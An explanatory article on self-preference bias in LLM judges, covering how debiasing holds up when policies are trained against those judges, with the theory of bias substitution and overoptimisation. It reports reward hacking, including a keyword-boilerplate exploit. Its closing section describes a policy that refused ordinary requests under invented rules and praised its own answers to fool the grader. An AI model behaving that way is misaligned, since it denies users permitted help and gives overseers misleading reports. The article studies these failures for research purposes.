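# How training against debiased language-model judges can get around self-preference mitigations

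## Self-preference in language-model judges, and how their scores train a policy

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores text or picks the better of two texts. Developers use judges to rank models on benchmarks, to select training data and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where another model, called the policy, learns to produce text that scores highly. Judges cost far less than human graders and often agree with them, but they have biases, including self-preference, the tendency to favour their own outputs. Researchers have found several ways to reduce self-preference on fixed collections of text, but they know much less about what happens when developers then train a policy against the altered judge.

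*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a very easy way to clean a showerhead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommend tying a bag of white vinegar around the head and leaving it to soak. Claude adds a caution about the finish, and Kimi suggests an optional scrub with a toothbrush. Two outside models graded the answers on a ten-point scale, giving averages of 9.25 and 9.375, a gap smaller than one step of the scale. If Claude then judged the two answers without names and picked its own, that one verdict would mean little, because the answers are about equally good and a judge has to pick one. A consistent tendency to pick its own answers across many matched pairs would be self-preference. To isolate that tendency, Yang and colleagues subtract a baseline built from comparisons that include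 none of the judge's own answers.

Many judges also favour whichever answer comes first, so testers usually run each comparison twice with the answers swapped. The effect can be large. In the panel of four open-weight judges in *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), swapping the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs.

A judge can also favor answers from other models in its family, meaning models from one developer that share a base model, training data or a distillation source (a larger model whose outputs served as training text for a smaller one). Awuni and colleagues kept every judge from scoring its own outputs and compared how much support each family's answers got from different judges. All four families received more support from their own family's judge than from the other three, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Judges also assigned roughly double the probability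 per token to text from their own family. Adding this predictability to the statistical model shrank the same-family effect by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues stress that this is a correlation.

Not all studies find that judges favor their own model family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no family-specific preference for any of three answer generators, and in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge was 2.78 points harsher on its own family than the other judges were. Family preference looks common, but anyone who plans to use a particular judge has to measure it for that judge and task.

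### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

Self-preference is legitimate when the judge's own answer is better and harmful when the rival's is objectively better. Telling the two apart requires tasks with known answers, so Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and code in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* They kept the pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. Among the pairs where the judge's answer was wrong and the rival's was right, harmful self-preference is the share in which the judge still picked its own.

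For Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest model tested, that share was 86% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Yet when the model picked its own answer on this set, it was correct in 96.57% of cases. Both figures can hold because a strong model is seldom wrong where a rival is right. Its self-preference therefore causes few wrong judgments on average, and these occur on problems it cannot solve.

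Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found a similar pattern in reading comprehension. As a judge, DeepSeek-V3 gave itself a 73% win rate against other models, compared with 66% under the answer key. Weaker models underestimated their own win rates.

### Does a judge recognise its own writing?

Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own outputs from those of others. The term means only that the model identifies the author of a text more accurately than chance, not that it is self-aware. Self-recognition depends on tells, which are features of a text that help identify the model that wrote it, such as a word the model uses often or its usual way of laying out a list.

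The idea that recognition drives the bias comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked each model, in separate questions, which of two summaries was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. It also favoured them by more than the difference in quality that people saw, since human annotators chose GPT-4's summaries over GPT-3.5's only 57% of the time.

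Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing. After training on 500 examples, both models exceeded 90% accuracy, and their self-preference rose in line with their self-recognition. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as judging length or counting vowels, showed the same relationship. The result made self-recognition the leading explanation for self-preference, although Panickssery and colleagues said that the correlation could not prove it was the cause.

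Later work supports part of this account. In Mahbub and Feng's harmful cases, recognition and preference correlated at 0.63. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that the bias followed explicit labels marking an answer as the judge's own or another's. When the task left no room for stylistic cues, self-preference was no longer significant after controls for quality and each judge's severity. This is some evidence against the rival explanation that judges simply favour text they find easy to predict, because each judge's own selections should still have been the most familiar to it. It is not decisive, because Awuni and colleagues' likelihood result comes from ordinary prose with its style intact.

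Whatever causes self-preference, removing model names is a weak remedy. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), the medical judges' self-preference fell by about eight percent when they saw the names.

### How much of the bias survives a control

A judge that cannot solve a problem may also be bad at grading it. It would then vote for wrong answers fairly often, including its own, even without favouritism. Neither the 2024 summaries nor Chen and colleagues' harmful rate rules this out.

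Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They took the questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference model's and recorded the probability that the judge voted for its own answer. Then they replaced that answer with one from a different model that had also lost to the reference, and had the same judge vote again. The question is just as hard for the judge, but neither answer is its own. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives the excess specific to the judge's own answers. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 54.1% and for other models' wrong answers with a probability of about 34%, an excess of 20 points.

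Across reproductions of four earlier studies, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The share varied widely, as a selection of the results shows.

| Judge | Task | Vote for own worse answer (%) | Excess after control (points) | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 (mathematics) | 54.1 | 20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU (knowledge questions) | 62.0 | 19.3 | 50 |
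| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4 | 23.3 | 58 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH500 | 21.4 | −3.8 | 50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval (open-ended instructions) | 43.5 | 22.9 | 324 |
| Gemma-2-9B | MATH500 | 40.8 | −1.6 | 106 |
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail summaries | 49.2 | −17.8 | 59 |
| GPT-4 | XSUM summaries | 47.2 | −22.8 | 104 |

Some judges still have an excess self-preference of about 20 points on one task but none on another. On MATH500, only two of eleven judges, both large Qwen models, still had a statistically significant excess, compared with seven of eleven on MMLU. The largest remaining excesses on these two tasks were in big, capable models, the kind a developer would most want as graders.

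On summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which were central to the 2024 finding, both score below zero, meaning they voted for other models' inferior summaries more readily than for their own. However, the replacement summaries for GPT-4 came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and the matching guarantees only that both summaries lost to the same reference. If the replacements were better, the control subtracts too much. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for subjective tasks, though they got consistent results with stricter matching on overall ability. The negative figures weaken the 2024 evidence but do not establish that GPT-4 is biased against its own summaries. At the other end of the table, the 20 points for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500 are based on 20 examples.

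The control also weakens the evidence for a proposed remedy, having judges reason at length before the verdict. Chen and colleagues had found that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they did this. With the control applied, the benefit was inconsistent, and in Qwen models reasoning seemed to increase the bias.

An auditor cares whether a wrong vote came from favouritism or from plain uncertainty. A policy in training gets the same reward either way.

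### One step of training against a judge

Many current training runs use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains an additional network to estimate how good an output ought to be. GRPO drops that network and compares outputs with one another instead.

A step begins with a prompt, for which the current policy writes a group of G different outputs. The judge reads each one and returns a score r. (A pairwise judge can do this job too, for example by comparing each output with a fixed reference answer.) The algorithm then converts every score into an advantage:

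Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

The update makes each token of an output more likely if the output scores above its group's average (a positive advantage) and less likely if it scores below (a negative advantage). Training repeats this over many prompts, with new outputs each time.

An example with invented numbers shows how a small bias affects training. Suppose the policy writes four equally good answers to the showerhead question, and the judge gives three of them 9.0 and the fourth 9.5 because it contains a phrase the judge favours. The mean is 9.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.217, so the three plain answers each get an advantage of −0.58 and the one with the phrase gets +1.73. The update then makes the phrase more likely, along with everything else in that answer.

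Suppose debiasing the judge shrinks the bonus from 0.5 to 0.05. The advantages stay the same, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. Real differences in quality within the group would dilute the small bonus, and a perfect tie in scores would produce no update. But when the outputs are otherwise equal, the advantages depend only on the direction of the bias, not its size. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how, in general, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which the scores vary little.

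Clipping and a KL penalty limit how far the policy moves. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio in one update. The KL penalty limits drift over the whole run by penalizing the policy for differing from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The difference is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions, and a weight β sets the penalty's strength. According to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), many implementations set β to zero, so no term in the objective keeps the policy near its starting point.

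Optimisation pressure is the tendency of training to move a policy towards whatever the judge rewards. The policy-induced distribution is the distribution of outputs the policy produces after this training, and it can differ considerably from the outputs used to test the judge. Reward hacking occurs when the policy gains reward without a matching gain in true quality.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives an example from a system that rewrote prompts automatically without changing model weights. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and the optimiser arrived at a prompt that wrapped every rationale in boilerplate full of them. Scores rose even though the boilerplate was meaningless.

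### Debiased judges and static tests

A debiased judge is a judge, or a judging set-up, that someone has altered to reduce self-preference. Three designs recur in the literature:

- A jury, the approach of *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), combines the verdicts of several judges, usually from different families.
- A paraphraser is a model that rewrites an output before the judge reads it, so as to remove the tells.
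- A steered judge runs with its internal activations shifted at inference time, in a direction that researchers have linked to the bias.

Yang and colleagues used a simpler method, having judges compare answers one quality dimension at a time, and cut self-preference by 31.5% on average.

Researchers mostly evaluate these designs with static tests, which use a fixed set of outputs that nobody optimised against the judge. For a jury, they measure how often the combined verdict matches human labels, or how much the outcome depends on which models are on the panel. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the panel's composition altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a family-balanced reference. For a paraphraser, researchers compare verdicts on the same answers before and after rewriting. Mahbub and Feng replaced two words with synonyms, and the judges became more accurate on the cases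 where their own answer was wrong. For a steered judge, researchers count how many biased verdicts change when the shift is on, and how many sound ones also change.

A good result on any of these tests describes how the judge behaves on existing text, but training produces new text and selects it by the judge's own scores. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that, for judges that check answers, a static probe can measure the false-positive rate (the share of wrong outputs the judge accepts) but not how often a policy will produce each kind of wrong output. No published experiment appears to have trained a policy against a judge debiased specifically for self-preference, so evidence on whether a bias reduced on fixed outputs stays reduced on outputs optimized for the judge's score has to come from theory, static studies and training runs against other judges.

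## Why a bias that static tests no longer see can still steer training

If a debiased judge's remaining bias changes few verdicts on a static test, it is often too small to matter for ranking a fixed set of answers. It can still matter in training, where the effect of a small bonus on the policy can grow exponentially with the size of the bonus.

### How a small bonus spreads

Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

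average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model and β is the weight of the penalty. For each prompt x, exactly one policy does this:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here y is an output, r is its reward, and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *EXACT* (2026) derives the formula by setting the derivative of the objective to zero, which makes the logarithm of π/π_ref equal to r/β plus a constant. The objective is strictly concave, so this maximum is unique. Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) credits Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) with deriving it independently in control theory.

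As an invented example, suppose a tell appears in 2% of the reference model's outputs. Outputs with the tell are exactly as good as outputs without it, but the judge adds 0.2 to their score, and β is 0.05. The odds of the tell start at 2 to 98, or about 0.02. Z(x) is the same for every output, so it cancels, and the odds rise by a factor of exp(0.2 / 0.05) = e⁴, or about 55. The new odds are about 1.11, so the tell now appears in about 53% of outputs.

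Shrinking the bonus helps a great deal, but how much is enough depends on β:

| Bonus for the tell | Share after training, β = 0.05 | Share after training, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 53% | 99.8% |
| 0.10 | 13% | 75% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 20% |
| 0.02 | 3% | 5% |

A static test on the reference model's outputs could easily miss the original bonus. The tell appears in 2% of those outputs, so a bonus of 0.2 raises the average score by only 0.004, and a sample of 500 outputs would contain about ten examples of it. After training, the tell raises the average score by about 0.1.

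The formula gives the end point of an ideal optimiser. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that PPO and GRPO only approximate this objective, so a real run may stop well short of 53%. Other choices push the share up. For example, with β set to zero, how far the tell spreads depends on the length of the run and the size of the updates.

Developers also sometimes replace the reference model with the current policy partway through training. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), optimising fully k times with these resets is equivalent to optimising once with β divided by k. In the example, a second round would raise the tell from 53% to 98%. In that paper's experiments, the equivalence held for the training reward, but true quality was significantly higher with resets than with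 a lower β. A bonus that compounds over several rounds may therefore do less damage than the formula suggests.

### How removing one bias can strengthen another

Even if the developer finds the tell and removes its bonus completely, the judge still rewards other features. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) studies what the policy does next. It defines bias substitution as the shift of optimisation pressure from a suppressed bias to a correlated one. The experiments use reward models, which developers train on preference data to output a score, but the theory covers any judge that returns a number, including one that reasons in writing first.

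A feature, in this theory, is any measurable property of an output, such as its length. It is spurious if expected quality does not depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed. To find out how much a judge relies on each feature, take a fixed set of outputs and fit the judge's scores as a weighted sum of the features plus a remainder. The best-fitting weights, which Lamparth and colleagues call the linear reliance, are

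g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[Φ r]

where Φ is the list of features and E is the average over the set. They call this set, which is the kind that static tests use, the audit distribution.

The standard fix for feature i subtracts its fitted contribution from the score:

r′ = r − gᵢφᵢ

On the audit set, the judge's regression weight on feature i is now exactly zero, and its weights on all other features are unchanged. A test on that set must find no reliance on feature i, because the fix used the same set to calculate how much to subtract. But the weights depend on the outputs as well as on the judge, so the same regression on outputs that a policy writes after training can give different weights, including a non-zero weight for feature i.

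The fix can make another bias worse, as an extension of the 2% example shows. Suppose 2% of the reference model's outputs contain the tell, another 10% have a confident tone, and no output has both. The judge adds 0.2 for the tell and 0.1 for the tone, and β is again 0.05.

| Kind of output | Reference model | After training, both bonuses in place | After training, tell's bonus removed |
|---|---|---|---|
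| Contains the tell | 2% | 40% | 1% |
| Confident tone | 10% | 27% | 45% |
| Neither | 88% | 32% | 54% |

The developer did not change the bonus for confident tone, and a static test would still correctly measure it at 0.1. But removing the other bonus raised the share of confident outputs from 27% to 45%, because they no longer competed with outputs that contained the tell.

The result depends on how the two features are correlated. If every output with the tell were also confident, removing the tell's bonus would make confident outputs rarer. If the features were independent, removing it would not affect confidence, but the judge's separate bonus for confidence would still raise the share of confident outputs from 10% to 45%. That increase would come from a bias the fix left in place, rather than from confidence replacing the tell, but the user would get the same overconfident text.

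Normalising rewards can strengthen the remaining biases even when the features are independent. Lamparth and colleagues point out that dividing rewards by their standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying β by that standard deviation. Removing a rewarded feature usually reduces the spread of the scores, which lowers the effective β. If a score were the sum of three independent features with equal variance, removing one would strengthen the push on each of the other two by about 22%. This is inferred from the formula, not measured by Lamparth and colleagues.

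To classify the result of a fix, Lamparth and colleagues compare two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They ask whether true quality changed and whether the average of any other spurious feature moved. The answers define five outcomes:

| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature moves |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success: the gain hides a new distortion |
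| Unchanged | No effect | Bias substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

The labels describe the effect of the fix, so a policy can still be badly biased after a "successful" one. In the independent case above, removing the tell's bonus would count as a success if it raised true quality at all, even if 45% of outputs used a tone that the judge overrates. A separate label covers fixes whose outcome depends on the audit set used to fit them. For instance, a length correction might succeed if fitted to human preferences but do harm if fitted to an LLM judge's preferences.

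### What a fixed test set cannot determine

The first of the paper's two theorems shows that no score computed on the audit set can reliably separate success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This applies to accuracy, win rate, correlation with length and any combination of such measures, even if the tester knows the true quality of every output in the set.

The proof is a constructed example with three features called style, tone and quality. The judge's original score is the sum of the three, while true reward is quality alone. The features are uncorrelated in the audit set, and the fix removes style from the score. Four developers each apply the fixed judge to a different starting policy. Every static score is the same for all four because they share the judge, fix and audit set.

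The starting policies differ only in how style correlates with tone and quality in their outputs. All three features are normally distributed, so the effect of training is easy to calculate. Removing style from the reward lowers the policy's average tone by the correlation between style and tone divided by β, and its average quality by the correlation between style and quality divided by β.

| Style–tone correlation | Style–quality correlation | Effect of the fix on tone | Effect of the fix on quality | Outcome |
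|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | None | Rises by 0.5/β | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | Falls by 0.5/β | Rises by 0.5/β | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | Slightly positive | Falls by 0.5/β | Falls slightly | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | None | Falls by 0.5/β | Overcorrection |

In the first row, the starting policy's more stylised outputs tend to be worse, so quality improves when the judge stops rewarding style. In the last row, those outputs tend to be better, so the style bonus had been raising quality by accident.

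The tone feature falls in the third row. This counts as substitution because the definition includes movement in either direction, though the word fits a rise better. Changing the style–tone correlation to −0.5 would make tone rise by the same amount.

This existence proof shows that identical static scores can accompany opposite results, but not how often that happens with real judges. Static scores do carry some information. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) with ten reward models of varying accuracy, in which static accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.61 with how well PPO-trained policies performed. That is useful for choosing between judges, but reward models with similar accuracy still produced substantially different results.

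The theorem also requires the audit set to differ from the starting policy's own outputs. If the developer samples the audit set from that policy and knows β, they can use the formula for the optimum to estimate what the trained policy will produce, by weighting each sampled output by exp(r/β). However, the estimate is unreliable when training favours outputs that the starting policy rarely writes. In the 2% example, about ten of the 500 outputs would carry 53% of the total weight, and a tell that never appeared in the sample would carry none.

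Ranking tests also can't detect changes in the scale of a judge's scores, even when the starting policy is fixed. Doubling every score leaves the order of the outputs unchanged, so accuracy and win rate stay the same, but the policy trains as if β had been halved. A debiasing method that changes the spread of a judge's scores can therefore change how strongly training rewards or penalizes every feature without changing any verdict.

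The second theorem shows that a developer can tell which of the five outcomes in the table occurred if they train policies on both the original and the corrected reward, then measure true quality and the other spurious features in each policy's outputs. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by these quantities. The measurements are hard to make in practice, because the developer needs a measure of true quality that does not share the judge's biases and a list of features to check. A clean result covers only the features on that list. Lamparth and colleagues turn these requirements into a testing checklist.

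### A training run with a length penalty

To look for bias substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, with GRPO. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus λ points for every 100 tokens of output. They ran four random seeds at each of three values of λ, for twelve runs in total, each for 600 steps with β at 0.02.

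They then tested the policies on questions outside the training set. MMLU measured multiple-choice knowledge, and TriviaQA measured whether a policy could produce a correct answer without being given options. For each TriviaQA answer, the policy also stated how confident it was.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
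| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. With the strongest penalty, responses were shorter, as intended, but the policy was more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA, and its confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. MMLU accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the penalty a success. With no penalty, all the TriviaQA measures stayed close to where they started, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the decline.

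Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful bias substitution. They explain it with earlier findings that models write longer, more hedged answers when they are uncertain, and that reward models give higher scores to confident answers. A length penalty discourages hedging, and the reward model does not penalize the confident answers that replace it.

The evidence for the accuracy loss is stronger than the evidence for its cause. Stated confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by fifteen, so most of the increase in calibration error came from wrong answers. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure refusals or directly test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change. The penalty could also have reduced accuracy in some other way, which would look more like overcorrection. The size of the loss is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval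 for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52. All the runs used the same policy model, reward model and training data.

A similar length penalty led to nearly the opposite behaviour in an experiment by Miao and colleagues (2025), which Lamparth and colleagues cite. Miao and colleagues trained three larger models with PPO. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusals. This evidence is weaker because they showed it through examples and did not compare it with an unpenalised policy. Still, the contrast between these refusals and the overconfidence in the other experiment suggests that developers can't predict what will replace a bias just from knowing which one they suppressed.

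### Re-testing published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections for length bias without training a policy. They generated 64 answers to each prompt with a small Llama model and used a reward model to select the best one. This best-of-N selection applies optimisation pressure, but it is limited to answers the Llama model has already written.

The first correction, by Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the scores. On the instructions in AlpacaEval, it nearly removed the correlation between score and length, cutting its average strength across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037.

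That correlation pools answers to different prompts, whereas selection compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Three of the reward models had switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the corrected models favoured longer answers instead.

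The effects on answer quality were mixed and mostly small. On AlpacaEval, the corrected reward models' choices did significantly worse than those of the originals for two models and significantly better for two, with win rates between 48.2% and 51.2%. On GSM8K, the largest drop in accuracy was from 71.5% to 67.9%, for one model. Lamparth and colleagues did not check whether other biases had grown, so the losses could come from either substitution or overcorrection.

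The second correction, by Fein and colleagues (2026), finds and removes a direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones. It weakened the within-prompt correlation for all five reward models on AlpacaEval and improved the win rate for four of them, by up to 4.4 points above parity. Single-feature corrections can therefore remain effective under selection. An independent comparison would be useful, because Fein and Lamparth helped develop this method and the team ran the competing method at a standard setting without tuning it for each reward model.

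GRPO also compares answers to the same prompt, so the gap between pooled and within-prompt measurements matters for training. Static tests of self-preference usually compare answers to the same question, which avoids this problem, but averaging over tasks can still hide differences between them. In Roytburg and colleagues' results, for example, Llama-3.3-70B kept a large excess self-preference on knowledge questions but none on mathematics. A developer training only on knowledge questions would face the larger bias, even if the average across tasks were small.

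Such checks are rare. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to establish a successful mitigation by the survey's definition. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence came from the re-test above. Twelve reported that optimised policies produced better outputs, but did not report what happened to a stated set of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the effect on policy quality. Many of these methods may work well, but their published results cannot rule out that a new bias replaced the old one.

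### From length to recognisable style

Lamparth and colleagues did not test self-preference, so applying their framework to it is an inference. The suppressed feature would be the model family's recognisable style. Other features that a same-family judge may reward, such as shared opinions, a familiar structure and a confident tone, could take its place.

Some evidence suggests that judges reward such features. Lamparth and colleagues cite studies in which reward models were sensitive to the style of particular models, inherited value preferences from their base models and favoured confident answers over hedged ones. A judge and a policy from the same family may share a base model, so they could easily share opinions too. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assign higher probability to text from their own model family, which suggests that judges may reward familiarity in general. If so,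 removing a few characteristic phrases leaves many other ways for a text to be familiar.

Whether any of these features would grow after debiasing depends on how it correlates with style in the policy's outputs. Claude's showerhead answer, for example, included a caution about the finish. If a judge recognised its own model family by such caveats and rewarded them, it would also discourage unhedged answers. Debiasing the judge would remove that pressure, and the policy's answers could become more confident, much as in the length experiment.

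Shared opinions probably work differently. An answer in the family's usual style is also likely to express its usual views, so removing the reward for style might make those views slightly less common. But they could still spread through training if the judge kept rewarding them directly.

Published measurements are little help in predicting whether such correlations will be positive or negative. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. But they also cite work by Beigi and colleagues (2026) in which a policy trained to exploit either sycophancy or verbosity became both more sycophantic and more verbose.

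Overcorrection is also a risk, especially for a strong model, which is usually right when it picks its own answer. If a model family's style correlates with correct answers in the policy's outputs, rewarding that style also favours correct answers. Removing that reward could then lower accuracy, as in the last row of the four-policy example, while a static test would still show that self-preference had fallen.

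The theory covers a single output to a single prompt, so it does not describe a policy that can build up a recognisable pattern over a long conversation. It also tracks only averages. A policy might learn to use its family's phrasing more on problems it cannot solve and less on the rest, leaving the average unchanged. The framework would then show no shift, even though the phrasing had become more common where harmful self-preference occurs.

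## What happened when policies were trained against judges with high static scores

Lamparth and colleagues proved, using a constructed example, that judges with identical static scores can produce opposite training results. Training runs published in 2026 produced a similar result with real judges. Nobody had debiased these judges for self-preference, so the runs are indirect evidence. They test whether a judge's good static score predicts its effect on a policy trained against it. A developer who approves a debiased judge based on a static test has to assume that it does.

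### Measuring quality with a second judge

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human graders, because asking people to rate a policy's outputs at every stage of training would cost too much. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to predict which of two answers the gold model preferred, optimised policies against the proxies, and then scored the policies with the gold model.

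The proxy's scores kept rising during training, while the gold scores rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, the gold reward under reinforcement learning closely followed the formula

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where a sets the early gain and b sets how fast it erodes. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The formula also implies that the whole gain is gone once d reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their policies peaked later and higher. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. It only made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much like ending the run early.

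In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) added the amount of training data to this account. In their theory, the true gain grows roughly as √min(K, log M), where K is the KL divergence the developer allows and M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Because the formula uses the logarithm of M, ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more units of divergence. The formula fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model well. It covers proxies trained on comparisons, but not a judge that a developer only prompts or steers.

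Gao and colleagues expected two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons to be equally robust to optimisation, and found weak evidence for this. If this were generally true, a static test would be enough to choose a judge. But their proxies all shared one architecture and produced scores in the same way. They also cautioned that their policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy actively, and that their formulas might fail for policies that could.

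### Judges with nearly equal agreement

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the design with LLM judges. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores, using about 164,000 examples. They trained the non-reasoning judges to output a score directly. They trained the reasoning judges first to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning (distillation), and then to match its scores through reinforcement learning.

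The static test used Krippendorff's alpha to measure each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 held-out examples. A score of 100 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train three policies with GRPO, starting from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Runs lasted up to 1,200 steps and used no KL penalty by default. Both the training judge and the gold judge scored the policies on held-out prompts during training.

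| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | What happened to the policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning 14B, with rubrics | 89.72 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning 8B | 89.34 | Large gain |
| Non-reasoning 14B | 87.82 | Reward hacking after an early gain |
| Reasoning 8B, medium effort | 85.99 | Smaller gain on average |
| Reasoning 8B, no distillation | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning 4B | 85.94 | Large gain |
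| Reasoning 4B, no distillation | 85.10 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning 8B, low effort | 79.88 | Reward hacking |

The judge with the highest agreement had 14 billion parameters and received a rubric written by the gold judge along with each prompt. Policies trained against it earned high scores from it, but their scores from the gold judge declined. The 8B reasoning judge had almost the same agreement, and policies trained against it scored well with both it and the gold judge. The difference in agreement, 0.38 on 738 examples, is probably too small to rank the two judges, so a developer with only the static results would have had no reason to expect opposite outcomes.

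The two judges with agreement scores of 85.94 and 85.99 are even closer. Policies gained gold reward when trained against the smaller judge, which had learned from the gold judge's reasoning. Training against the larger judge, which had learned only from the gold judge's scores, led to reward hacking. The plain 14B judge scored almost two points higher on agreement than the 4B reasoning judge, but training against it produced worse results by the gold judge's standard.

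### Which changes to the judge mattered

Larger non-reasoning judges delayed reward hacking and raised the peak gold score, as Gao and colleagues' formula would suggest, but every policy was hacking its judge by the end of training. Rubrics raised the 14B judge's agreement by about two points but did not prevent the decline in gold score.

Reasoning helped only when the judges learned from the gold judge's reasoning and reasoned at length. The low-effort, medium-effort and high-effort judges wrote averages of 43, 200 and 982 tokens before a verdict, and the policies' gold scores improved with each increase. Judge size also mattered, as policies trained against a 1.7B reasoning judge still declined, though less severely than those trained against a non-reasoning judge of the same size. A Qwen3-4B used as a reasoning judge without fine-tuning quickly gave its policies higher scores, but their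 gold scores improved very little.

Liu and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty when training the Llama policy against the plain 14B judge. They tested four weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and the policy hacked the judge in a similar way at each one. A rough calculation suggests why these weights may be too small. If one output scores one standard deviation above another, and the standard deviation in GRPO's normalisation stays fixed, then ideal optimisation would multiply the ratio of the first output's probability to the second's by exp(1/β), where β is the penalty weight. At β = 0.1, the heaviest penalty tested, this is a factor of about 22,000. A much heavier penalty might work, but it would also hold back real improvement.

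### Why higher gold scores did not mean better answers

Liu and colleagues read the outputs of the Llama policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had learned to mislead the gold judge. It refused ordinary requests, justified each refusal with a rule it had invented, and added a favourable assessment of its own response. For example, when a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, the policy declined, and the gold judge accepted the invented rule and gave the refusal 9 out of 9. The policy used this strategy consistently in more than 100 outputs that Liu and colleagues inspected by hand.

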